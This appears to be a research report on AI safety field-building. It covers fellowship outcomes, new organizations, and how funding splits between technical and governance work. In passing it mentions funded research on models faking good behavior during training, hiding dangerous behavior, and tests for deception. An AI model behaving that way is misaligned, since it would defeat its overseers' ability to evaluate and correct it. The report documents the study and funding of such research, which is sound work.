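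| Horizon | July 2026 | no figure | over 90% in full-time policy or government jobs | no figure |

These results could change a lot if they included the people who weren't traced. The 2024 survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reached 46% of the alumni. About 56 of the 72 respondents (78%) were working on alignment. If none of the 85 missing people were, the true figure would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. People who have left a field are usually less keen to fill in its surveys, so the true figure is probably below 78%.

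The 2025 MATS survey is larger but harder to use. MATS's breakdown for 106 of the respondents shows about 95% at an AI safety organization and 81% at a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models). Those percentages can't both refer to each person's single current job, and MATS's summary of the same data puts the share at safety organizations at 50–80% or more. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

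Outcomes looked worse when MATS followed up with scholars who had stayed on for an extension in 2024. By December, 61% worked full-time on AI safety and 17% hadn't found a job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join one and did.

MATS now advertises that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Its figure for those who graduated before 2026 is 75%. GovAI's figure is 60%, but it counts only longer-term jobs in AI governance. The other 40% includes graduate students, people in temporary jobs and people who moved into other AI safety work, and MATS would count many of them as successes.

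Horizon's figure, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), has the opposite problem because it can include jobs unrelated to AI. It counts any policy or government job, and Horizon also places people who work on biotechnology, so a former fellow who now advises a committee on vaccines would count.

### Which jobs are hardest to fill?

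Employers of technical researchers mostly say they lack senior people, while governance employers want people who know how government works. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organizations had plenty of promising junior applicants but too few experienced researchers to supervise them. Some had the money to hire more staff but still couldn't take them on.

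In governance, many technically strong candidates didn't know what different agencies do, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how a rule gets made. Interviewees thought people learn this mainly by working in government, which Horizon's placements let them do. MATS did fewer governance interviews, so there is less evidence for these findings.

GovAI reports growing demand for operations and communications staff, program managers, and people who deal directly with policymakers. In 2026 it planned a trial "Applied Track" for these non-research roles within its London summer fellowship. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. Neither track belongs clearly to technical research or governance, since an operations manager, for example, can work for a laboratory or a think tank.

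In the interviews, employers said they currently want technical researchers who can run experiments quickly on an established agenda, but they expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations thought people who can invent new research agendas would become more valuable. If employers are right, there will be fewer of the jobs that some technical trainees are now preparing for.

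These statements don't show how many vacancies there are in technical research or in governance. Counting advertisements, for example on 80,000 Hours' job board, would miss part of the demand. The employers in MATS's interviews relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted, and a job filled that way may never appear on a board. An organization that can't supervise another junior researcher may not advertise, even if it has plenty of work.

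### BlueDot's grants

Most of the 1,276 grants BlueDot had made by November 1, 2026 paid for projects, events, travel and learning rather than career changes. By late November, BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* listed 1,362 awards for these purposes, worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each on average. Its *Career Transition Grants* listed only 84 awards, worth $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each.

All 84 appear to date from 2026. Manifund found that BlueDot had given $12,012 before then, less than the usual minimum for one career grant. BlueDot's pace in 2026 is faster than that of Coefficient Giving's earlier program, which moved to BlueDot in September 2026. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* (2025) records $6.7 million over three years, about $2.2 million a year, for people working on any global catastrophic risk.

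BlueDot doesn't divide its totals by field. A career grant can pay for research, policy work or technical work, and some recipients are going into biosecurity. The 84 people slightly outnumber GovAI's whole 2025 cohort, so knowing which fields they entered could noticeably change an estimate for 2026.

Horizon also gives career grants of up to $100,000, which are easy to classify as governance work because they are for AI policy careers. It had approved 15 by early 2026, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

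### From trainees to staff

Some people do more than one fellowship. In the LinkedIn collection, 19% of Talos alumni took another fellowship afterward, as did 10% of GovAI's and 7% of MATS's. Adding cohorts together counts these people more than once, which probably inflates the governance total more than the technical one.

Other fellows already have careers they may well go back to. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a Marine Corps pilot working on autonomous aircraft and an associate professor of public administration. They may use what they learn for years without joining an AI governance organization.

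Graduates can also stay in the work without being included in the staff count. A Horizon fellow who takes a permanent job with a Senate committee is doing what the program intended, but wouldn't appear in McAleese's count. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes a fellow who pursued work with the UN and the US government, spent time at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. She could have been counted while at GovAI and then left out once she was at Microsoft.

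Technical graduates of programmes such as MATS who join an AI company may work on its products instead of safety.

The reported job outcomes give a rough idea of the effect. Applying GovAI's 60% to the 148 governance trainees of 2025, including Horizon's 20, and MATS's 80% to the 157 technical ones gives:

governance share of those who stay = (0.6 × 148) / (0.6 × 148 + 0.8 × 157) ≈ 89 / 214 ≈ 41%

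The drop from 49% is probably smaller than it looks, because GovAI defines success more strictly. But a later count of staff at AI safety organizations could show an even lower share, since it would leave out most of the fellows who went into government.

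## How many new organizations has each side gained since 2023?

According to the founding years in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, 30 technical and 20 governance organizations started between January 2023 and September 2025. Governance had a wave of foundings in 2023 and 2024, though technical work still gained more organizations each year. The technical surge had begun by 2021, and the rate of technical foundings has risen only slightly since.

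### Foundings by year

McAleese reports totals of 70 technical and 49 governance organizations, but his tables give founding years for only 69 and 45. The last column shows the share of each year's new organizations that work on governance.

| Year | Technical | Governance | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 22% |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 41% |
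| 2024 | 15 | 11 | 42% |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 2 | 29% |

The number of new governance organizations rose from 8 in 2020–2022 to 20 in 2023–2025, while the number of new technical organizations rose from 26 to 30. Governance's share of new organizations rose from 24% to 40%. If the four governance organizations missing from the table all started after 2022, its 2023–2025 share would be 44%.

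Since 2023, governance has partly been catching up. From 2016 to 2019 it gained 11 organizations, including GovAI and CSET, while technical work gained 8. Over the next three years, technical work gained far more organizations than governance did. Governance accounts for 39% of all organizations started before 2023, almost the same as its share since then.

Some rows are not new organizations. Four are government bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute (listed in both tables), its American counterpart, the EU AI Office and the British research agency ARIA. Others are a safety team at Meta, a university research group, and MIRI, a much older organization that changed direction in 2024. The London Initiative for AI Safety does field-building. Excluding all of these leaves 25 technical and 16 governance organizations.

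McAleese also missed at least three governance groups that started in or around 2023: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and the Center for AI Policy. Adding them gives:

governance share of new organizations = 19 / (19 + 25) ≈ 43%

On this count the two sides tied in 2023, with eight each, and technical work led by 13 to 9 in 2024.

The correction may overstate governance's share, because McAleese's list is missing technical groups too. Catalyze's *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* presents the groups that went through a London incubator in the winter of 2024–25. McAleese lists one of them, Luthien, but not Anchor Research, Aintelope or Live Theory, which all do technical work. Adding those three brings governance's share back to 40%.

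### Was 2024 really a record year?

The 2026 history of the field calls 2024 a record, with 24 foundings against 7 in 2025. These counts aren't independent support for McAleese's figures, because the compiler took new organizations from an analysis of the field's growth on the EA Forum that is almost certainly McAleese's. His two tables together list 26 foundings for 2024 and 7 for 2025. One of the two that the history doesn't count is probably MIRI, whose change of direction the compiler recorded as a pivot rather than a founding.

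Both counts depend partly on how thoroughly each author searched. The compiler covered recent years more thoroughly than early ones, and warns that this makes 2024 look busier. McAleese searched online in 2025, which makes existing groups easier to find than closed ones. A three-person laboratory that opened in 2021 and closed in 2023 could easily be missing, so the earlier totals are probably too low.

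Closures alone are unlikely to explain the increase in new governance organizations. They would explain it only if governance had gained 20 organizations in 2020–2022 and McAleese had missed 12 of them because they had closed. The technical increase is much less certain, because it would become a decrease if McAleese had missed five technical groups from the same period.

The fall in 2025 is also doubtful. When a reader suggested that growth was leveling off, McAleese pointed out that the year wasn't over. Seven foundings in about nine months is a rate of nine a year, still only a third of the 2024 figure. But very young organizations often have no website or staff page, so a search in 2027 would probably find more 2025 foundings than McAleese did.

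### The best-known new organizations

The sizes below are McAleese's 2025 estimates of full-time staff, except for the Center for AI Policy, whose director published its size.

| Organization | Started | Country | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | | | | |
| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | US | Opinion polls and advocacy on AI | 1 |
| IAPS | About 2023 | US | Policy research and fellowships | No figure |
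| ControlAI | 2023 | UK | Campaigns against superintelligence | 10 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | About 2023 | US | Lobbying and policy research | No figure |
| Center for AI Policy | June 2023 (closed 2025) | US | Lobbying Congress for strong safety laws | 10 at its peak |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | US | Scenarios of AI development | 5 |
| MIRI (relaunch) | 2024 | US | Campaign for an international halt | 5 |
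| **Technical** | | | | |
| METR | 2023 (2022 as ARC Evals) | US | Tests of what AI agents can do | 31 |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | UK | Tests for deceptive behavior | 19 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | International team | Interpretability | 8 |
| Palisade Research | By 2024 | US | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behavior | 6 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | US | Interpretability, as a company | 29 |
| LawZero | June 2025 | Canada | Yoshua Bengio's work on AI that doesn't act as an agent | 10 |
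| Resolution | Announced July 2026 | – | Alignment research | No figure |

McAleese's tables are the only source for most of the founding years. He doesn't list IAPS or Americans for Responsible Innovation, and their dates are the least certain. METR's date depends on whether it is counted from its start inside another organization or from when it became independent.

Some of the staff counts look wrong. McAleese lists one full-time person at the AI Policy Institute, but SFF recommended $1.6 million for it in 2025, enough for a much larger staff.

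### MIRI's move from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) focused mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). It changed its strategy in 2023, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why early the next year in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had also made policymakers and the public more willing to discuss that risk, so government action looked more likely. MIRI now thought politics had better odds than research, though it still wasn't optimistic about politics.

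MIRI's top priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, followed by explaining its views to a wide audience and then research. Duleba (2024) summed up the aim as "Shut it Down" in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*.

One reader of Bourgon's post supported the change but wondered whether people hired for their technical ability could do policy work. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

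MIRI set up a communications team and a technical governance team, and kept a much smaller program of alignment research. It also did some work in Washington, though a member of the communications team told Roko that MIRI's charitable status limited this work. In 2025 it put most of its effort into a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller.

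MIRI still attracted funding after the change. In late 2025 it held its first fundraiser since 2019, with a goal of $6 million. Individuals gave $1.80 million and matching money brought the total to $3.41 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That was 57% of the goal but still MIRI's most successful fundraiser ever. The matching money was almost certainly SFF's pledge, because it came to $1,607,000, the same amount to the nearest thousand dollars that SFF recommended for MIRI in 2025. Further large donations then helped roughly triple MIRI's reserves.

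McAleese's tables record this change of strategy as a technical organization with 10 people closing in 2024 and a governance organization with 5 people opening the same year. The change therefore affects both counts, even though no new organization was founded.

### The rise and closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, according to a 2025 fundraising appeal by its director, Jason Green-Lowe. Most of the volunteers left soon after CAIP hired its first professionals that winter.

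CAIP published a model law in April 2024. The 2025 version would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block any system that hadn't passed. By May 2025 the staff had held 406 meetings in Congress. They persuaded three offices to accept edits to draft bills, none of which passed. Green-Lowe mainly hoped to have a plan and contacts ready if a disaster made Congress want to act.

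CAIP raised money easily at first. Green-Lowe estimated that in 2024 it took about 80 hours to recruit each new employee and about one hour to raise the money for that person's salary. CAIP grew to ten people by January 2025, at a cost of about $1.6 million a year.

Then its funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe named eight funders who turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. By May, CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. A private donor had pledged money to a sister organization that CAIP was setting up as a charity, but IRS delays held up the gift. CAIP closed soon afterward. In its last regular newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus attributed the closure to "a lack of funding".

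The funders' reasons for losing interest are less clear. Green-Lowe wrote that none of them offered specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that CAIP wasn't a good use of money.

A former employee later put more of the blame on CAIP, saying it hired too quickly and gave people jobs that didn't suit them. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, and two founding members left early. The employee also thought funders set too high a bar for advocacy because they feared it could entrench bad policies or turn AI safety into a partisan issue.

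These explanations are compatible, since a funder who worries about backfiring will care more about a lobbying group's internal problems. But CAIP's closure is poor evidence that funders were abandoning governance. SFF, which had supported CAIP, gave most of its largest AI grants to governance groups that year, and MIRI had its record fundraiser a few months later.

### Size, legal form and survival

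Most new organizations on both sides are tiny. In McAleese's tables, excluding the government bodies and other rows removed earlier, the median new technical organization has three people and the median new governance organization has five. The averages are almost equal, at 7.0 for technical and 6.6 for governance, because METR, Goodfire and Apollo employ 45% of the staff at the new technical organizations. McAleese guessed many of the smaller numbers, so the gap between the medians is weak evidence of a real difference.

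The two sides differ more clearly in legal form. A technical group can become a company if someone will pay for its tools, as Goodfire, Gray Swan and Virtue AI have done. The first two have raised tens of millions of dollars from investors. Some founders keep both options open. Catalyze Impact described Wiser Human, a group in its incubator, as probably a nonprofit but exploring for-profit opportunities.

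Governance groups rarely have a for-profit option. In the United States, most choose between two nonprofit forms, charity and social welfare organization. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a social welfare organization, which let it lobby freely but left it with fewer possible donors.

Nobody has good figures on how many new organizations have survived. McAleese records three closures among technical organizations, at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a New York University research group, but all three started before 2023. His governance table has no column for closures and omits CAIP, a recent governance organization that has closed. The 2026 history doesn't list CAIP among its closures either, so a reader relying on either source would wrongly conclude that every recent governance organization survived.

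A technical group can also leave the field by being acquired, not just by closing. Palo Alto Networks bought the AI security company Protect AI for $634.5 million, and a buyer like that may keep the engineers but change what they work on.

Few of the new groups publish a list of donors, so it is hard to compare how much each side depends on a single funder. Nonprofits on both sides can rely heavily on Coefficient Giving, which has made large grants to Resolution and IAPS. A technical company that loses a grant can turn to customers or investors, but a think tank usually can't. CAIP had several donors and still lost most of its income within a year. Having many funders may offer less protection than it seems to, because funders who talk to one another can change their minds together.

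### Efforts to create more organizations

In 2026 several funders set out to increase the number of organizations. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a bet that a lot of philanthropic money is coming and that the field has too few organizations. The largest effort is Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched on September 9, 2026, according to Manifund. It invites founders to start organizations that reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding:

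| Stage | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Test an idea and build a team over 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Set up a large organization, or expand a proven one |

Applicants don't need a legal entity for the first stage, and they can request seed money within three months if they make quick progress. Coefficient Giving invites promising candidates to write a proposal, then holds a short pitch meeting and aims to decide quickly. It prefers nonprofits but will consider public-benefit corporations, which are companies whose legal form includes a social purpose. It will also consider new teams at existing organizations, which a count of new organizations would miss.

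To find more founders, Coefficient Giving is using talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. It is especially interested in people at the leading AI companies who might do more good by starting something themselves.

Coefficient Giving's Tailwind is open to both kinds of work but seems to lean toward technical founders. *Project Tailwind* compares what AI needs with aviation's accident investigators, medicine's trial regulators and finance's independent auditors, all of which are closer to governance. But the skills it lists as most wanted include machine learning research, building secure hardware or software, and red-teaming. The list also includes auditing and communication, but not experience in government, law or diplomacy. This combination suits technical governance and evaluations better than policy advice or lobbying.

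Coefficient Giving's governance side made an earlier appeal in December 2025. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* was more balanced, listing gaps in both policy work and information security. Founders can also bring Tailwind their own ideas, so its wanted list doesn't determine what it will fund.

Tailwind could easily fund more new organizations on one side while giving more money to the other. One technical grant the size of Resolution's $160 million equals 80 pre-seed grants of $2 million. If most of the small grants went to governance and a few very large ones went to technical laboratories, governance would gain more organizations while its share of funding fell.

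Halcyon Futures leans more clearly toward technical work. Mike McCormick founded it in 2023 as both a nonprofit and a venture capital firm, according to Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*. It looks for accomplished leaders in other fields and helps them start AI safety or security organizations, providing seed money, introductions to co-founders and sometimes a board member. It helped launch more than 20 nonprofits and companies in its first two years, and the total has since reached 30. Granted AI counts at least 13 companies in Halcyon's venture fund.

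MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, a page for trainees who want to found organizations, lists projects Halcyon wants. They include defending critical infrastructure, protecting model weights, securing AI agents, and building extremely secure computing facilities, as well as field-building projects such as better ways to recruit people into AI safety. The only item close to governance is using public information to monitor large clusters of AI chips, which could help a government check whether a developer or another country was keeping its promises.

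## What activities make up the technical half and the governance half?

What the money buys can change a lot even when governance's share stays near half. In 2024, about half of Open Philanthropy's technical spending went to tests of AI models, but the largest technical grants announced since then mostly pay for research on alignment and control. Governance work leans toward research over lobbying at Coefficient Giving and among US staff, but much less so at SFF.

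### Technical grants up to 2024

The October 2024 blog post *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* gives the most detailed breakdown of Open Philanthropy's technical grants by topic. It takes the grants for risks from advanced AI from the public grant database and labels each one as policy or non-policy. It then sorts the non-policy grants by topic, usually from the grant's name alone, and warns that there were "definitely errors".

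At that point the database listed $28 million of technical grants for 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) received 68% of the money, mostly because of a single call for benchmark proposals. All other technical funding had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the author projected $10.8 million for 2024, 83% less than in 2022.

The projection seems to assume that grants would continue at the same pace until December:

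0.32 × $28 million ≈ $9.0 million in ten months, or about $10.8 million in twelve

That assumption is risky because a few large grants can determine a year's total. Berger later put the full year at $46–50 million, of which about $25 million (50–54%) went to benchmarks. The other $21–25 million went to other technical work, about twice the amount projected for it.

Other technical funding had still fallen by 60–66% since 2022. Some of that fall may have been in field-building and forecasting, because the post's "non-policy" grants included those too.

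### What technical money has bought since

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, covered 21 research areas in five clusters, going well beyond tests of what models can do. Open Philanthropy marked some areas as favorites and warned that it would hold proposals in others to a high standard.

| Cluster | Areas | Favorites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
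| Attacking models to find failures that developers tried to prevent | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehavior, such as faking good behavior during training | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Making models' internal workings easier to see | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting behavior from theory | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The favorites on Open Philanthropy's list were mostly experiments on existing models. The three areas with a high bar were new kinds of transparent model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and completely new ways to align superintelligence. Open Philanthropy said the list favored areas its evaluators already knew, so it isn't a ranking of what the field needs most.

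At least four of the call's 21 areas involve testing, including tests of whether a model could hide dangerous behavior. But the tests are mostly of safeguards and research methods, and Open Philanthropy ran a separate call for better tests of models' capabilities.

The $40 million planned for the technical call was about a quarter of the $157 million that the technical team gave in 2025. The team hasn't published a breakdown by topic, but for benchmarks to still make up half of its giving, spending on them would have had to triple, to about $79 million. The largest technical grants described earlier went to Redwood Research's work on control and to FAR.AI, not to benchmarks.

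The contrast is sharper in 2026. Resolution's $160 million for alignment research is 2.6 times all the non-evaluation funding that the October 2024 post counted for 2022, the peak year. Redwood's new grant is again for control. The boom in benchmarks therefore looks short-lived as a share of the technical team's spending, though the dollar amount may have kept growing.

SFF's grants changed in a similar way. In 2023, the testing group ARC Evals received about 40% of the technical money in SFF's largest grants, but in 2025 no testing group was among the three largest technical recipients.

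### Do evaluations mostly serve governance?

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim that funders paid for tests mainly because regulators needed them. If the full claim were true, much of the technical half would be governance work.

The American and British governments use Open Philanthropy's benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team also supported a group of software engineers who write tests for the UK's AI Security Institute, with money that would normally count as field-building. Its governance team funds tests too, including RAND's Canary project, so money for tests meant for governments can come from three different budgets.

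But Berger also named OpenAI and Anthropic as users of the benchmarks. In early 2025 both companies said their models might soon be able to help someone design a biological weapon. A company can use benchmark results to decide what safeguards a model needs, whether or not a regulator asks for them.

In its technical call, Open Philanthropy gave two other reasons for funding research, neither of which depends on new regulation. It wanted to keep AI agents with roughly human abilities under control, and to find safety methods that would still work on far more capable systems.

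Benchmark grants made up half of the technical money in 2024, so even if all of them had been for governments, the other half would have been for something else. The benchmark share was probably smaller in 2025 and 2026.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* raises a different worry, that tests would show when dangerous systems emerge but wouldn't stop anyone from building them. On that view, the value of an evaluation depends partly on whether someone can persuade companies or governments to act on the result.

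### What governance money pays for

Governance work includes at least five activities:

- Policy research studies which rules and agreements would help. GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) mainly do this.
- Advocacy and lobbying try to get particular rules adopted. The Secure AI Project works on bills in state legislatures, for example, while PauseAI US has more than 15 local groups that urge people to contact their representatives.
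- Public communication includes the AI Policy Institute's opinion polls and MIRI's bestselling book.
- Placement programs such as the Horizon Fellowship put people with technical knowledge into government offices.
- International work deals with treaties and bodies such as the United Nations. It can be research, advocacy or diplomacy.

No major funder publishes totals for these activities, but the governance team's call for proposals leaned toward research. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists six subject areas: technical governance, policy development, policies for leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Lobbying and public communication aren't separate areas, but existing organizations could also ask for general support and spend some of it on advocacy within the limits of charity law.

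Coefficient Giving's best-documented governance grants from 2025 fit this pattern. They all went to research organizations (IAPS, RAND and GovAI), but they make up only a fifth of what the governance team gave that year. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group that closed in 2025, found one clear exception in the public lists, a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies.

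SFF put more of its money into politics. The eight governance groups among its 20 largest recipients in 2025 received $9.3 million:

- $4.0 million (43%) went to groups that mainly campaign, lobby or address the public: the AI Policy Institute, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.
- $3.3 million (35%) went to think tanks and research groups: RAND, GovAI, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Oxford China Policy Lab.
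- $2.0 million (22%) went to the AI Futures Project, which does research but writes its scenarios for a wide audience.

Some of the campaigning groups, such as MIRI, also do research, but research clearly didn't dominate SFF's largest governance grants the way it dominated Coefficient Giving's published ones.

### Counting researchers and advocates

In spring 2025, as CAIP was running out of money, its director Jason Green-Lowe began *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts arguing that the field had too many researchers and too few advocates. He clearly stood to benefit from that conclusion, but he made the only detailed count of the two groups.

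Green-Lowe looked up the staff of US organizations on their websites and on LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people with titles such as "communications director" or "government relations associate" as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organization did. The count came to 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates:

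202.5 / 55.75 ≈ 3.6 researchers per advocate

Advocates therefore made up about 22% of the total. Green-Lowe didn't publish the underlying list, because many groups prefer to keep a low profile, so readers can't easily check how he classified anyone.

Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates depends on whom he counts and how. He left out Epoch AI's 22 staff, and adding them as researchers raises the ratio to 4.0. He also left out CAIP's own ten people, and counting them all as advocates lowers it to 3.1. To allow for researchers who also brief policymakers, he assumed that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a full-time advocate. That gave roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to one.

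A larger gap in the count is that it excludes government employees and people who do field-building. Green-Lowe ranks activities by how many steps they are from changing AI companies' incentives. Government action is at level 0, advocacy at level 1, drafting laws at level 2, commentary and new policy ideas at level 3, and general theory at level 4. Placement programs such as Horizon's try to improve what happens at level 0, yet he counts them on neither side of his ratio.

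Funding probably leans further toward research than staffing does. CAIP cost about $160,000 a year per employee. At that rate, 56 advocates would cost $9 million a year, compared with the more than $140 million that Coefficient Giving's governance team gave in 2025. The former CAIP employee's best guess for direct advocacy was about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all AI safety funding. But the employee assumed total funding of $800 million, well above the $566 million in Manifund's bulletin for 2025.

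### How many advocates should there be?

Green-Lowe wants more advocates than researchers. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor can help a thousand builders but three are little use to one builder. He also expresses the value of governance work as Q × P, where Q is the quality of the field's ideas and P is its political power. If nobody promotes the ideas, P is close to zero and their quality hardly matters.

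The formula by itself supports a more even division than he wants. Suppose that Q rises in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates. With about 258 people in total, the best split would be 129 of each:

current split: 202.5 × 55.75 ≈ 11,300

even split: 129.1 × 129.1 ≈ 16,700

The even split between research and advocacy comes out 48% better. Giving advocacy more than half makes sense only if extra research adds less than extra advocacy. Green-Lowe thinks it does add less, and lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or promoted.

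His critics could accept the formula and still disagree, because political power does harm if the policy is a bad one, which was Muehlhauser's reason for caution about advocacy. Green-Lowe replies that almost any sensible regulation would be better than none. He estimates that CAIP's proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. Against that he sets a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, valued at $1 million each:

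0.001 × 1 billion × $1 million = $1 trillion

The benefit is much larger than the cost, assuming the regulation would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks it might increase the risk would weigh that benefit against a large possible loss. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how confident anyone can be in a particular policy, and a more accurate count of advocates wouldn't settle it.

### Do funders favor research because they are researchers?

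Green-Lowe blamed the imbalance partly on who works at the funders. He used public biographies to count the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and 5 with political experience at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF.

The figure of 5 is a rough estimate. Green-Lowe found only one person who definitely had the experience he was looking for. He counted five uncertain cases, including jobs that Longview hadn't yet filled, as half a person each, and ten people with about a year of political work as 15% of a person each. The resulting ratio of almost four to one is similar to his ratio for the field, but that doesn't show bias, because a field made up mostly of researchers will supply funders with mostly researchers even if the funders treat every application fairly.

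Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, defended Open Philanthropy, saying it had practically co-founded CSET and regularly consulted people with policy experience. Its core AI teams had only about ten people, who already needed many other skills, so he thought also requiring long political experience would set an extremely high bar. Green-Lowe answered that most people at CSET and RAND are researchers too, and that he meant people who had worked on campaigns, served in government or led advocacy groups.

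In SFF's feedback to CAIP, one recommender said they had mostly deferred to people in Washington, and another said that stronger US policy groups had used up the available money. Neither explanation suggests a general dislike of policy work. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund gave two reasons why the fund's public records show little policy work. Policy organizations could already hire many junior people, who therefore didn't need individual grants, and the fund's link to effective altruism made it awkward to publicize some of its policy grants.

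Green-Lowe's other complaint was that funders don't use formal scoring, so applicants can't tell what would count as success. Open Philanthropy's governance call published criteria, including cost-effectiveness, the project's risks and the applicant's track record, but it gave no weights or target numbers, which were the main things he wanted. One fund manager told him that cost-effectiveness in this field was so hard to estimate that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment.

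Some funders were already hiring political staff. Green-Lowe credited Open Philanthropy with recruiting a genuine political expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for a US policy specialist that June. Coefficient Giving set up a separate US policy team in 2026.

### Does governance money carry less political weight than its share suggests?

If most governance money pays for papers, a governance share near half could greatly overstate the effort that goes into changing laws. Green-Lowe's count supports this for the United States in 2025. No one has published a newer count, though *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of the think tank CeSIA, used the same 3.6 ratio in July 2026.

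The CeSIA post reports that its author knows of fewer than five core AI safety organizations that spend even part of their time on the United Nations. It also reports that, of 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover". In Brussels, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society groups.

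The keyword counts probably understate the field's presence, because safety groups often avoid those words in public. About ten organizations reportedly made a joint submission that named no specific risk, even though most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. CeSIA declined to sign the submission and sent its own. Still, advocates who don't mention catastrophic risk can do little to persuade officials that it matters.

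The post also reports that 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. It describes only about three of them as champions of the issue. Advocacy and the rapid progress of AI may both have contributed to the increase, and nobody has separated their effects.

Research can also influence politics when it reaches the right people, as in Muehlhauser's example of the nuclear disarmament program. A count of job titles doesn't show whether a paper's author ever meets a legislator. Green-Lowe advised researchers to spend eight hours getting a paper to a decision-maker for every four weeks they spent writing it.

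## How much does the split depend on how it is counted?

Different ways of counting the same grants can change the governance share by as much as 35 percentage points. The biggest differences come from how people classify tests, date multi-year grants and treat money that funders haven't itemized. Counting a dollar twice usually matters much less. The table shows the effect of each choice in one documented case.

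| Choice | Money counted | Governance share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models as technical or as governance | SFF's largest grants, 2023 | 14% or 49% |
| Mixed organizations as all technical or all governance | SFF's largest grants, 2025 | 70% or 83% |
| Field-building left out of the total or included | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 47% or 34% |
| CSET's grants left out or spread over their terms | Probably Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 43% or 63% |
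| Unitemized money as all technical or all governance | Philanthropic funders, 2025 | 35% or 60% |
| One gift to a pooled fund counted once or twice | Philanthropic, public and company money, 2025 | 35.0% or 34.4% |

### Border cases and general support

Epoch AI's $68 million grant is hard to classify as technical research or governance work because Epoch informs policymakers but doesn't campaign for particular laws. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the example of estimating how many developers a proposed regulation would cover. Epoch's smaller grants from Coefficient Giving are also mixed. One provided $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers, which a regulator could use, and another provided $70,000 to improve a mathematics benchmark.

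General support is even harder to classify, because the recipient decides how to spend it. In April 2024 FAR.AI received $2.16 million over three years, and Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024) places the grant under capacity-building. But FAR.AI is mainly a technical laboratory, so the grant counts as field-building if grants are sorted by the funder's program and as technical if they are sorted by the recipient's main work.

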